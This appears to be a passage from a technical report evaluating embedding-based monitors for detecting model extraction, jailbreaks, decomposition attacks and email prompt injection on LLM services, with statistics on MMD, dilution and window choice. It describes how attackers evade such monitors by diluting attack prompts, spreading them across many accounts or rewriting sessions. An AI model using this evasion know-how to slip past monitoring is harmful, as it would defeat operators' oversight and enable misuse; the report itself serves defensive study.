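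The study does not show that MMD is the best general test for a difference between two samples, because none of the six is another test of that kind. *Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams* (2026) compared methods on artificial drift that rearranged embeddings without moving their average. MMD had an AUC of 0.782, the highest of six conventional methods, but a method based on the shape of the point cloud reached 0.858. That experiment did not involve attacks.

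### Changing the encoder or the threshold

Liu and colleagues repeated the MMD test with each of five encoders. It flagged between 0.3% and 1.7% of benign windows, and its recall, averaged over the five attack fractions, ranged from 89.8% to 94.1%. The encoder mattered more when attack prompts were rare. At an attack fraction of 5%, recall ranged from 52.0% with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to 72.1% with e5-base-v2. The default encoder reached 60.9% in this run.

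e5-base-v2 had the highest recall and flagged only 0.6% of benign windows, so its recall did not simply come from accepting more false alarms. But an operator facing an unknown attack could not have known in advance that it would be the best of the five.

The threshold also matters mainly for rare attacks. On five of the pairs, lowering it from the 95th to the 90th percentile raised recall at a 5% attack fraction from 74.4% to 83.6%. It also raised the share of benign windows flagged from 0.0% to 1.6%, or about 107 false alarms a day in the invented service. These five pairs were easier than average, since recall across all 14 was only 59.0% at the 95th percentile.

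The study also varied the window size, which has a large effect on the detection of rare attacks. It tested the detector against attackers who adapt to it, and with reference samples that already contain attack prompts.

### Why so few benign windows were flagged

A threshold at the 95th percentile of benign distances should flag about 5% of benign windows, but MMD flagged 0.3%. This is probably because the threshold comes from distances between single pairs of batches, while the detector compares an average of 20 distances with it. Averages vary less than single distances, so they rarely exceed the threshold.

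The size of this effect can be estimated. Suppose every batch is an independent sample from the same benign distribution. About a quarter of the chance variance in a squared MMD then comes from the similarities within the window, a quarter from those within the reference batch, and half from those between the two. Averaging over L reference batches leaves the first part unchanged and divides the other two by L:

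$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{average of }L\text{ distances})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{one distance})}\approx\frac14+\frac{3}{4L}$$

With L = 20 the ratio is about 0.29, so the standard deviation falls to about 54% of that for one distance. If the distances followed a normal distribution, the threshold would lie 1.6 standard deviations above the mean for a single distance and 3.1 for the averaged score, and about 0.1% of benign windows would exceed the threshold after averaging. Squared MMD has a longer upper tail than a normal distribution, so a somewhat higher rate is unsurprising.

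This explanation is inferred from the method, but one of the study's experiments supports it. With one reference batch per window, so that the threshold and the score were of the same kind, MMD flagged 5.3% of benign windows. It flagged 0.3% with five batches, 1.1% with ten and 0.3% with twenty. The last three figures differ by only a few windows out of 700.

The threshold therefore flags far fewer than 5% of benign windows. An operator who wants to flag 5% should calibrate with the averaged score, by drawing many benign windows, averaging each one's distance from 20 reference batches, and taking the 95th percentile of those averages. This threshold would be lower and would detect more of the rare attacks.

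The 0.3% figure, about six of 2,100 benign windows, is also less certain than it would be with 2,100 independent tests. The eight BERT-API pairs use only four sets of benign prompts, each twice, and the windows in a run can share prompts because they all come from the same held-out fifth of the data.

### Do the datasets make the task too easy?

In most pairs, the attack and benign prompts come from different datasets, so the detector may partly be picking up differences between the datasets. Fomin's classifiers could usually identify which dataset a prompt came from, which raised a similar concern. In the Model-Leeching pair, both sets of prompts are SQuAD questions, but the attacker's are inside a template. MMD detected every attack window, even at an attack fraction of 5%, but the template alone may explain this. On a live service, many honest customers also send templated prompts, because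 their software writes them.

The BERT-API attacks give the best evidence of how much the result depends on the source of the text. For each benign dataset, the study tested one set of attack prompts made of random words and another of real Wikipedia text. The table gives MMD's recall at an attack fraction of 5%.

| Benign prompts | Attack made of random words | Attack made of real text |
|---|---|---|
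| Film reviews (SST-2) | 88.0% | 52.7% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| SQuAD questions | 86.0% | 4.0% |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 90.7% | 4.0% |

Recall fell in all four cases when the attacker used real text. The two lowest results come from SQuAD and BoolQ, benign datasets built around Wikipedia articles, whose questions probably resemble the attack prompts in subject. These two pairs also account for nearly all the missed attacks at an attack fraction of 10%, where recall was 60.7% for SQuAD, 51.3% for BoolQ and at least 99.3% on the other 12 pairs. The overall recall of 93.7% combines both groups, and a new attack could belong to either.

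The benign prompts are also less varied than general chatbot traffic. Film reviews resemble one another, so a few Wikipedia sentences stand out among them. The reviews are a reasonable model of traffic to a service that classifies reviews, but not to one where people ask for recipes, code and legal advice. Only the medical pair uses benign prompts from real chatbot users, and it covers a single subject. On that pair, MMD detected 46.7% of windows with 5% attack prompts and all windows with 10% or more.

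### What random draws leave out

Liu and colleagues build each benign window by drawing prompts at random from a fixed collection. This treats prompts as independent, ignoring who sent them and when. In real traffic, one customer may send 30 questions about the same contract. If a window of 1,500 prompts comes from 50 customers who each send 30 nearly identical prompts, it contains little more variety than 50 independent prompts. Two such benign windows can differ by chance far more than two windows of randomly drawn prompts.

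Random draws also spread temporary interests evenly across the windows. If homework questions surge in the week before school exams, every window gets slightly more of them, and the threshold does not reflect how different that week was.

Khilar tested MMD on weeks of real conversations from WildChat, treating each anonymized IP address as an account. The study replaced 50 benign accounts with 50 accounts controlled by one attacker. Each attacker account sent about as many prompts as a typical benign account, for a total of about 1,640 a week. A detection counted only if the detector raised an alarm with the attack present and did not raise one on the same week without it.

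| Attacker's prompts | Attacks MMD detected |
|---|---|
| Generated maths problems (MetaMathQA) | 60% |
| Generated programming tasks (Magicoder) | 32% |
| A narrow group of real users' prompts | 27% |
| Generated instructions on many subjects (Alpaca) | 1% |
| Random real users' prompts | 1% |

The attacker controlled between 14% and 50% of the accounts in a window, though possibly a smaller share of the prompts. Liu and colleagues detected every window at attack fractions of 25% and above, so the drop in detection is large. MMD missed the attacks that were most like ordinary chat. The Alpaca result is especially concerning because someone copying a general-purpose model may want prompts on many subjects.

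False alarms were also much more frequent. Khilar aimed for a false positive rate of 1%, but MMD flagged 11.6% of benign weekly windows, even though the study calibrated on whole past weeks and compared each week with recent traffic. Khilar attributes the problem to changes in the number of accounts and in what people ask, both of which affect most of the statistics tested. With a threshold chosen in hindsight to flag exactly 1% of the benign test windows, MMD still detected only 58% of the maths attacks, so poor calibration explains the false alarms but not the missed attacks.

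Khilar's test differs from the original test in its encoder, attacks and calibration, so the fall in performance cannot all be due to using real weeks of traffic. WildChat is also a consumer chat log, and business traffic may be more regular. Even so, testing on real weeks is closer to deployment than testing on random draws, so an operator should expect results nearer to Khilar's until tests on its own logs show otherwise.

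### From extraction to jailbreaks

The procedure works for any kind of prompt, but the detection rates generalize much less well because they depend on an attacker sending many prompts.

A single jailbreak in a window of 1,500 prompts is an attack fraction of 0.07%, and Liu and colleagues' test already missed about 40% of windows when attacks made up 5% of the prompts. Timing also matters, because an alarm halfway through an extraction campaign can still stop the attacker from collecting the rest of the answers, but an alarm after a successful jailbreak comes too late to prevent the answer it produced.

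Some jailbreaks produce many prompts. An automated search may try hundreds of versions of a prompt before one works, and many accounts can send the same template at once after it spreads online. A test on windows of traffic is more likely to detect these jailbreaks, especially if the operator gives each account its own window.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) reports the closest such test. Its prompts include jailbreaks from public collections, harmful requests with optimized suffixes, and reworded harmful requests. Leong used MMD to compare windows of 100 prompts with a reference sample of harmless prompts, based on embeddings from inside four safety classifiers. MMD detected the change in all 120 test streams. It also flagged five of 120 benign windows (4.2%), close to the intended 5%. This false alarm rate varied from 0% to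 10% between classifiers, but that may be chance, since each classifier had only 30 benign windows.

This is encouraging evidence that jailbreaks can change the distribution of embeddings, but the test was easy in several ways. Every prompt in an attack window came from the shifted collection, so the attack fraction was effectively 100%. Most of these prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were not, so MMD could have detected the harmful subject matter rather than the jailbreak style. Some of the reworded requests were actually refusals from the model Leong had used to reword them, which gave MMD another difference to detect.

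The embeddings also came from classifiers already trained on labelled examples to separate harmful from harmless prompts. A general sentence encoder has no such training and might place the two closer together. A test of the original proposal would need a general encoder, real traffic with a few jailbreaks mixed in, and harmless prompts that match the jailbreaks in subject and style.

*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (2026) takes a related approach. It compares batches of prompts using hidden states, the vectors a language model computes while processing a prompt, and needs only a reference sample free of attacks. The motivation is a finding by Davies and colleagues that jailbreaks refined over repeated attempts can get past even the strongest defences that check one prompt at a time. On a collection of jailbreaks against Llama 3, the new test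 detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests.

The test also identifies which features of the hidden states changed. These features divided the jailbreaks into two groups: those that wrap a request in elaborate scaffolding and those that ask directly. Benign prompts divided the same way, so a monitor that responds to scaffolding could also raise an alarm when honest users start writing more elaborate prompts.

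## How rare an attack can be before a window hides it

With windows of 1,500 prompts, Liu and colleagues detected most extraction attempts at an attack fraction of 10% and far fewer at 5%. Real attacks can be much rarer. We can estimate the window size needed to detect them from the definition of MMD, and it is discouragingly large for a monitor that pools the traffic of a whole service.

### Why dilution costs so much

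If a window has attack fraction ρ, its kernel mean embedding is a weighted average of the embeddings of benign traffic P and attack traffic Q:

$$\mu_{\text{window}}=(1-\rho)\mu_P+\rho\mu_Q$$

Subtracting $\mu_P$ leaves $\rho(\mu_Q-\mu_P)$. The window therefore moves away from benign traffic by ρ times the full gap, and the squared distance is:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(\text{window},P)=\rho^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(Q,P)$$

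When attacks make up 10% of a window's traffic, the squared distance is 1/100 of its value for a window that contains only attacks. At 5% it is 1/400, and at 1% it is 1/10,000.

In a window of n prompts, chance also moves the mean embedding by about $1/\sqrt n$, which adds roughly 1/n to the squared distance. The attack stands out only if $\rho^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(Q,P)$ is several times larger than 1/n, so the window size must grow in proportion to $1/\rho^2$. Halving the attack fraction therefore requires four times as many prompts. The larger window contains twice as many attack prompts, so an attacker whose prompts make up a smaller share of the traffic can send more of them before the monitor detects the attack.

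*Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* proves a version of this for large samples. It sets $\rho=h/\sqrt N$, where N is the total number of prompts in the two samples and h is a constant. As N grows, N times the squared distance converges to the sum of the chance variation that exists without any attack, a random term proportional to h, and a fixed shift proportional to h². The chance of detection then depends on h and approaches 100% as h increases.

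The proof assumes that attack prompts fall only in regions where benign prompts also occur. If they fall in regions with no benign prompts, a method that examines prompts one at a time might need only one attack prompt to detect the attack. The first arrives after about 1/ρ prompts on average, or 10,000 prompts at ρ = 0.01%. MMD doesn't have this advantage, because it averages the unusual prompt with all the others.

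The rule also holds Q fixed while the window grows. *On the Optimality of Kernel-Embedding Based Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (2017) analyses a worst case in which the difference between the distributions can become finer as the samples grow. For a mixture, its result for the standard MMD test implies that the window must grow like $1/\rho^4$, though a slightly modified MMD needs a smaller window.

### What the window-size results show

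Liu and colleagues varied the window size on five of their 14 pairs of attack and benign prompts. The last two columns of the table give nρ², which is proportional to the ratio of the attack's squared distance to the chance variation, and recall.

| Prompts in window (n) | Attack fraction (ρ) | Attack prompts | nρ² | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 5 | 0.25 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 1 | 4.8% |
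| 1,500 | 5% | 75 | 3.75 | 74.4% |
| 1,500 | 10% | 150 | 15 | 93.6% |

Across the window sizes tested, the detector flagged between 0.0% and 1.2% of benign windows. A recall of 1.2% may therefore be no better than flagging windows at random.

Recall rises with nρ², as the rule predicts. But it would rise in the same order if it depended only on the number of attack prompts, nρ, so this doesn't establish that ρ should be squared. A better test would compare 1,500 prompts at 5% with 375 prompts at 10%, because the rule predicts that attacks in the two sets are equally easy to detect.

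Liu and colleagues also report recall close to 100% for attack fractions of 25% and above at every window size, including 100 prompts. In a window of 100 prompts with 25 attacks, nρ² is 6.25, so the rule predicts recall between 74.4% and 93.6%. The rule seems to slightly underestimate recall for small windows with many attacks.

### From 15 prompts to 375 million

In the invented service, 1 prompt in 10,000 is an attack. Scaling up from 1,500 prompts at an attack fraction of 5% gives:

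$$1{,}500\times\left(\frac{0.05}{0.0001}\right)^2=375\text{ million prompts}$$

If a service receives 10 million prompts a day and 1,000 of them are attacks, the operator would have to collect 37.5 days of traffic, including 37,500 attack prompts, for roughly the 74.4% chance of detection in the table. A one-day window would give the same chance only if the attacker sent about 6,100 prompts that day.

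Now suppose the operator gives each account its own window, and half of one account's prompts are attacks. The same calculation gives 1,500 × (0.05/0.5)², or 15 prompts.

Both figures are extrapolations far outside the tested range, and the approximation is less accurate at both ends. Ordinary traffic changes over 37.5 days, and a larger window measures this benign drift more precisely without removing it. The reference sample would also need hundreds of millions of prompts, because its chance error doesn't shrink when the window grows. Real prompts are not independent, so even 375 million may be too few.

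The estimate for the single account is probably too optimistic. Taken literally, the rule implies that four prompts are enough when an account sends only attacks. But four tax law questions from an honest user also differ greatly from the service's average traffic. A threshold that allows for differences between honest accounts would be higher, and the monitor would need more than 15 prompts to detect a shift above it.

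Even so, the two estimates differ by a factor of 25 million. In the extraction study, changing the statistic or the encoder had a much smaller effect. At an attack fraction of 5%, switching from MMD to Mahalanobis distance, or from the default encoder to the best one, raised recall by 11 or 12 percentage points. An operator will therefore probably gain more by choosing whose prompts to pool than by finding a better distance measure.

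### Choosing whose prompts to pool

Each way of dividing the traffic is vulnerable to a different kind of dilution.

| Window | What dilutes the attack | If the attacker uses many accounts | If histories are short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole service | All other customers' prompts | The window still contains every attack prompt | Little effect |
| One account | The attacker's own harmless prompts | Each window contains only part of the attack | New accounts have too few prompts |
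| One session | Harmless prompts in the same session | Each window contains an even smaller part | Many sessions are too short to judge |
| One conversation | Harmless opening turns | The attack can continue in a new conversation elsewhere | Nearly every window is short |

Smaller windows also produce more false alarms. Suppose the invented service's 10 million daily prompts come from 500,000 accounts that send 20 each. If the monitor flags 0.3% of benign windows, windows that each hold one account's daily prompts produce about 1,500 false alarms a day, while windows of 1,500 prompts produce about 20. Keeping false alarms at 20 a day would require a false positive rate of 0.004% per account. To set a threshold for that rate from data, the operator would need many more than 25,000 benign accounts, since only about one in 25,000 should exceed it.

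Four recent studies tested detectors on conversations, sessions, accounts and groups of sessions. None used MMD, so their results can help in choosing a window but don't show how often an embedding-shift monitor would catch these attacks.

### Conversations and the number of turns

A conversation window keeps all the steps of a multi-turn jailbreak together, but it contains few prompts. MMD also ignores the order of the prompts, so a gradual escalation gives the same distance as those prompts shuffled.

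Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, used the order of each conversation's turns by treating the conversation as a path through embedding space. They calculated features such as the path's length, the distance between its ends and how often it returned to the same region. Their data were 7,525 attacks on four models, all using Crescendo, an automated method that escalates a request over several turns. Each attack lasted up to eight turns, and 69.6% succeeded. Simple classifiers using the path features distinguished successful attacks from failed ones with an AUC of 0.991.

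The number of turns explained most of this apparent success. Successful attacks ended after 3.3 turns on average, while failed attacks continued to the limit of eight. Removing the turn count from the features made almost no difference, because the path gets longer with every turn and so carries the same information. Ozmen and Majumdar then used only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least six. This left 2,926 conversations, and the AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. Under a simple statistical model, they attributed 95.1% of the squared separation between the two groups to conversation length.

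Some of the remaining signal appeared early, with an AUC of 0.61 from the first two turns. But the study compared successful attacks with failed ones and included no benign conversations. A feature that helps predict whether an attack will succeed may be useless for telling attacks from ordinary chat. Similarly, the guard model Llama Guard 4 performed no better than chance on the first four turns, but it might still be able to separate attacks from harmless conversations.

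Conversation length can also make MMD misleading, because distances calculated from fewer prompts vary more by chance. An operator who uses conversation windows should compare each window with benign conversations that have the same number of turns.

### Sessions

In *Inference-Layer Security*, Lee (2026) argues that a user's session is a good compromise between a single prompt and an account's whole history. A single prompt that trips a safety filter could come from a curious researcher or contain a typo, while an account's whole history obscures when an attack began.

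Lee found no public dataset of labelled misuse and so simulated one for an imaginary provider. Lee trained a classifier made of many small decision trees on features of each session, including the timing of requests, refusals, shared IP addresses and the account's activity over the previous week. About 3.2% of the test sessions were malicious.

| Labels used for the evaluation | Malicious sessions found at a 1% false positive rate | Area under the precision-recall curve |
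|---|---|---|
| True labels from the simulator | 99.3% | 0.993 |
| Simulated labels from the provider's own enforcement | 37.9% | 0.313 |

The last column summarizes the share of flags that are correct as the threshold changes, with 1 as a perfect score. Both rows use the same classifier. The enforcement labels were late and sometimes wrong, and they left many attackers unmarked, so the evaluation counted many correct flags as errors. An operator who tests an embedding monitor against past enforcement decisions could underestimate it for the same reason.

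Lee acknowledges that the near-perfect score is an optimistic upper bound, because the simulated data are cleaner than real logs. The score is also weak evidence for prompt embeddings, because the clearest difference between attackers and honest users in the simulation is that attackers' requests arrive at regular intervals, which embeddings do not record. Attackers' prompts are also more repetitive, but the sessions are otherwise similar. An active extraction session has about 33 requests, compared with about 25 for a heavy honest user, and both look harmless to a safety filter.

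The simulated extraction campaigns show how session windows avoid dilution. A campaign has 12 accounts on average, and each behaves like an ordinary user for about the first ten days. An all-time account window would mix this harmless traffic with the later attack, but a session window would not. Once active, 12 accounts with four sessions a day would send about 1,600 prompts. That is 0.016% of the invented service's traffic, but nearly all the prompts in those sessions would belong to the attack.

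### Keeping only the most suspicious prompts

An attacker can dilute an account's traffic on purpose. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studied decomposition attacks, in which a weak model without safety training splits a harmful task into harmless-looking questions for a stronger model, then combines the answers. On 50 hard biology questions, asking GPT-5 directly produced the correct answer only 1.3% of the time, mostly because it refused. With decomposition, the rate was 50.6%.

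These attacks are hard to detect from single prompts. LlamaGuard had an AUC of 0.60 on the split-up questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89. Brown and colleagues also plotted the activations of a small Llama model. Jailbreaks lay near the questions that models refuse, while the split-up questions lay mostly near benign ones. If a sentence encoder also places the split-up questions near benign ones, the gap between P and Q will be small, and the required window will be larger even without dilution.

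Brown and colleagues then tried to identify harmful users. A classifier that read a user's most recent prompts, fewer than 100 at a time, worked well when about half of those prompts were harmful. It failed when the attacker added many benign prompts, which lowered the share of harmful prompts and pushed earlier ones out of the window.

The study's alternative keeps the 30 most suspicious prompts from each user's history, as scored by the trained LlamaGuard, and passes them to a second model for a verdict. With Llama-3-70B as the second model, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With LlamaGuard itself, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Adding benign prompts still increased false alarms considerably. The users were also artificial, each assembled from 10 to 400 prompts from the study's own datasets.

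The dilution rule suggests why selecting prompts can help. Suppose a user has sent 400 prompts, of which 20 are attacks, so nρ² is 1. If we keep only the 30 most suspicious prompts and they include all 20 attacks, the attack fraction rises to 67% and nρ² to about 13. An embedding monitor could do the same, but it would have to compare these prompts with the 30 most suspicious prompts of benign users, because those are unusual too. The gain depends on a score that ranks the attacks highly. LlamaGuard's score came from labelled examples, which an operator doesn't have for a new style of attack.

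*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) uses embeddings to select messages, without any examples of the attacks under test. The method measures how far each message lies from sentences that follow the AI agent's policy, and stores the surprising ones in a buffer of up to 50 entries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then reads the buffer and decides whether an attack is taking place. Azarafrooz compared this with giving the same model one session at a time, or the full log of all sessions.

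The benchmark has 26 synthetic attacks spread across sessions, and 28 benign scenarios, half of which resemble attacks. For a second version, another model rewrote the suspicious sessions until as many as possible got past the single-session check.

| What the model read | Original attacks detected | Rewritten attacks detected | Benign scenarios flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 12 of 28 |
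| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 28 |
| Buffer of surprising messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 28 |

With all sessions pooled in one log, the model missed six rewritten attacks that it had detected from a single session, even though the longest log filled only about 15% of the model's context window. Azarafrooz attributes these misses to dilution by harmless-looking sessions.

The buffer had the best overall results, but the reason is uncertain. None of the attack scenarios had more than 40 messages, so the buffer never reached its limit of 50 and never had to discard a message it had admitted. The improvement could have come from leaving out unsurprising messages or from the different instructions the model received with the buffer. Azarafrooz also warns that the confidence intervals overlap with so few scenarios, and treats the differences as directional.

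### Attacks from many accounts

Account windows and buffers work only if the operator can connect an attacker's prompts. Brown and colleagues assume that the provider can trace them all to one user. An attacker can break that assumption by using many accounts, although getting them takes money and effort. The extraction campaigns that Anthropic described averaged about 670 exchanges per account, enough for a substantial window. Reducing this to 15 per account would have required more than a million accounts instead of 24,000. A jailbreak that needs only a few prompts doesn't need many accounts to keep the number per account low, and a new account may have no history to add to the window.

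The operator can link accounts through payment details, IP addresses or devices, then pool their prompts to restore a high attack fraction. In Lee's simulation, though, more sophisticated campaigns share less infrastructure and are harder to link. A window over the whole service needs no links, but it can detect only very large attacks. It might detect a jailbreak template that thousands of unrelated users copy on the same day, even if each user's own window contains only one or two attempts.

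## Scoring one prompt at a time

If each window holds only one prompt, harmless traffic cannot dilute an attack, and the operator can act before the model answers. The kernel distance still works on a single prompt, but it no longer compares two distributions, so the monitor becomes an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector.

### From distance to density

A single prompt x has the kernel feature vector φ(x), and benign traffic P has the mean embedding $\mu_P$. Expanding the squared distance between them gives:

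$$\lVert\phi(x)-\mu_P\rVert^2=k(x,x)-2\,\mu_P(x)+\lVert\mu_P\rVert^2$$

Here $\mu_P(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[k(x,y)]$ is the average similarity of x to benign prompts. The last term is the same for every x. With a Gaussian kernel, k(x, x) is always 1, so only the middle term varies, and a prompt scores higher the less similar it is to benign prompts on average.

An operator estimates this average from m reference prompts $y_1,\dots,y_m$. If the embeddings have d coordinates, dividing the average by the constant $(2\pi\sigma^2)^{d/2}$ gives:

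$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{m\,(2\pi\sigma^2)^{d/2}}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This is a kernel density estimate, a standard way to estimate how densely the benign prompts lie around x. Ranking prompts by their distance from the benign mean embedding, farthest first, therefore gives the same order as ranking them by estimated benign density, lowest first.

The earlier example has four reference prompts, at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3), with σ = 1. A new prompt at (3, 0) has an average similarity of 0.25 to them and a squared distance of 0.75. At (6, 0), the similarity is 0.003 and the squared distance is 1.24. The squared distance cannot exceed 1.25, however far the new prompt is from the reference prompts.

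The bandwidth σ affects the ranking. When σ is very small, the closest reference prompt dominates the sum, so the score ranks prompts by distance to their nearest neighbour. When σ is very large, the score ranks them by distance from the average benign embedding, which can be misleading. For example, with σ = 4.24, the median distance between the four reference prompts, the empty centre (0, 0) has an average similarity of 0.78 and the reference prompts have 0.65, so the monitor would rate a prompt at the centre as more ordinary than any reference prompt.

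This is common in high dimensions. In a bell-shaped distribution with 1,000 independent coordinates of standard deviation 1, the density is highest at the centre, but almost every sample lies about 32 units away from it. *Forte* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024), a method for detecting unusual images, therefore looks for atypical inputs, whether or not their density is low.

Scoring prompts separately also discards information about how often each kind of prompt occurs, so it can miss an extraction campaign made up of thousands of harmless-looking requests.

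### Nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis distance

A nearest-neighbour detector embeds the new prompt, finds the k closest prompts in the reference sample, and uses their average distance as the score. Some versions use only the distance to the k-th closest. The operator then sets the threshold using benign prompts left out of the reference sample, for example at the 99th percentile of their scores. The method makes no assumption about how benign prompts are distributed. However, a harmless prompt on a rare subject may have no close neighbours and so score high, and every new prompt requires a search through the reference sample.

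Mahalanobis distance summarizes the reference sample by its average m and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together:

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(x-m)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-m)}$$

Suppose benign prompts have a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 0.5 in another. A prompt 2 units from the average scores 0.67 if it lies in the first direction and 4 if it lies in the second. The calculation is fast once the operator has estimated Σ, but it treats benign traffic as a single ellipsoid. If customers mostly ask about cooking or programming, a prompt in the empty space between those two clusters can lie well inside the ellipsoid and get a low score.

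*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) tested both scores on ordinary sentence embeddings, as baselines for its own method. Both did badly on AdvBench, a collection of direct requests for harmful help. The nearest-neighbour score had an AUC of 0.42 and Mahalanobis distance had 0.27. An AUC below 0.5 means that a harmful prompt usually looked more ordinary than a safe one, probably because a short, plain instruction resembles many others in the reference sample, whatever it asks for.

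### Trust the Typical

Ganguly and colleagues' own method describes each prompt by its position among its neighbours, then learns which descriptions are normal for safe prompts. It draws a ball around each reference prompt, just large enough to reach that prompt's k-th nearest neighbour in the reference sample. It draws a ball around each test prompt in the same way, but using the *other test prompts* as neighbours. It then uses these balls to compute four features for each prompt.

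| Feature | Value for a test prompt | Depends on other test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if the prompt lies inside any reference ball, otherwise 0 | No |
| Density | Number of reference balls that contain the prompt, divided by k times the number of reference prompts | No |
| Recall | Share of reference prompts inside the test prompt's own ball | Yes |
| Coverage | 1 if any reference prompt lies inside the test prompt's own ball, otherwise 0 | Yes |

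Despite its name, the recall feature has nothing to do with the share of attacks that a detector flags.

The method computes these features with three sentence encoders, giving 12 numbers per prompt. It then fits a model to the numbers from safe prompts only. The model is either a Gaussian mixture, which describes the numbers as a sum of bell-shaped clusters, or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of them. A prompt whose 12 numbers fit the model poorly gets a high score.

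The main reference sample has about 40,000 prompts from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, which are public collections of instructions and conversations. The study's appendix adds a fourth collection, Anthropic's hh-rlhf, although Ganguly and colleagues say elsewhere that even the preferred responses in that dataset contain a lot of toxic text. The method needs far fewer examples, as it reaches AUCs of around 0.90 with 1,000 safe prompts.

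Ganguly and colleagues report a "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", which they define as the share of safe prompts flagged when the threshold catches 95% of harmful ones. But their figures seem to be the share of harmful prompts missed when the threshold flags 5% of safe ones. In one test, with 250 safe and 46 harmful prompts, the reported rate was 4.35%, which is 2 of the 46 harmful prompts but not a whole number of the 250 safe ones. The rates in another test, with 1,500 safe and 600 harmful prompts, also correspond to whole numbers of prompts only in the harmful set. The table uses this second definition and gives the results for the one-class support vector machine.

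| Benchmark | AUC, nearest neighbours | AUC, Mahalanobis | AUC, Trust the Typical | Harmful prompts missed by Trust the Typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 2.0% |
| Davidson | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 3.5% |
| AdvBench | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.96 | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 45.4% |
| HarmBench | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 58.5% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 68.0% |
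| BeaverTails | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 87.6% |
| XSTest | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 87.6% |

OffensEval and Davidson are collections of offensive social media posts, which are very different from instructions to a chatbot. The other six consist mainly of harmful requests, and the results on them are much weaker. Trust the Typical had the highest AUC on AdvBench and JailbreakBench, but at least one guard model or commercial moderation service did better on each of the other four.

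The interpretation of the false positive rate matters a lot in practice. If the JailbreakBench result held on the invented service, with its 10 million prompts a day, the method would catch 546 of the 1,000 daily attacks and flag about 500,000 benign prompts. About one flag in 900 would be a real attack, compared with one in 83 for PromptGuard 2 in the earlier calculation.

### A lone attack in a benign batch

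Trust the Typical does not really score one prompt at a time, because two of its four features, recall and coverage, depend on the other test prompts. Suppose a batch of n test prompts contains a single attack. The attack's ball extends to its k-th nearest neighbor among the other test prompts, which are all benign. Those benign prompts come from the same distribution as the reference prompts, so each reference prompt has a chance of exactly k/n of falling inside the ball. Ganguly and colleagues derive the same value for a benign prompt. An unusual prompt just gets a larger ball, so neither recall nor coverage can reveal an attack that is alone in its batch.

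When the batch contains many similar attacks, each attack's nearest neighbours are other attacks. The ball around each attack is then small and holds few or no reference prompts, so the two features become very informative. The study's test sets contained up to 10,000 harmful prompts per benchmark, which favours these features.

Ganguly and colleagues measured how much these features contribute on four benchmarks. With all four features, the method missed between 0.1% and 1.6% of harmful prompts. With only precision and density, which work on a single prompt, it missed between 20.8% and 34.9%, and its AUC was between 0.95 and 0.97. The two-feature results better indicate how the method would perform against rare attacks, although the benchmarks the study names for this comparison contain toxic text and plainly unsafe prompts, not a new style of jailbreak.

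The choice of encoder also matters. When the study repeated the toxicity tests with a four-billion-parameter embedding model, the AUC on OffensEval fell from 0.99 to 0.89. This is some evidence against the authors' view that the method is robust to different encoders.

### Comparing an email with its cleaned version

*Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* sounds like the monitor in this report, but it measures something else. Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, compare an email that contains a prompt injection with a cleaned version *of the same email*. There is no reference sample of ordinary traffic. The score for an email x and its cleaned version x′, with encoder f, is one minus their cosine similarity:

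$$\text{drift}(x,x')=1-\frac{f(x)\cdot f(x')}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert f(x')\rVert}$$

The emails come from LLMail-Inject, a public collection of attacks on an email assistant. GPT-3.5 rewrote each one, keeping its original task and removing the malicious instructions. Sekar and colleagues also generated pairs in which both versions were clean. The drift should be large when the rewriting removed an attack and small when there was nothing to remove.

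The test used 51,603 pairs, half of which contained an injection. With encoders taken from Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2, the method flagged about 95% of the injected emails and between 2.2% and 5.5% of the clean ones. With a smaller sentence encoder, it flagged 82% of the injected emails and 1.7% of the clean ones.

The name "zero-shot" is not quite accurate, because Sekar and colleagues first fine-tuned each encoder on labelled pairs from the same dataset to separate injected emails from clean ones. They also set the threshold with the aim of flagging about half of all pairs, which matches the share of attacks in the test but would be far too many on a live service.

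An operator would also need a cleaned version of every incoming email. If a language model can reliably remove new kinds of injection, it has already done most of the detection, and the operator could pass on the cleaned email. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether new attacks lie far from ordinary prompts.

### Adding unsafe examples

kNNGuard also uses nearest neighbours, but its reference bank contains unsafe prompts as well as safe ones. Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan (2026), in *kNNGuard*, report that across six domains it matched or beat trained guard models on F1, a score that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. It needs no training, and an operator can adapt it to a new policy by replacing the examples.

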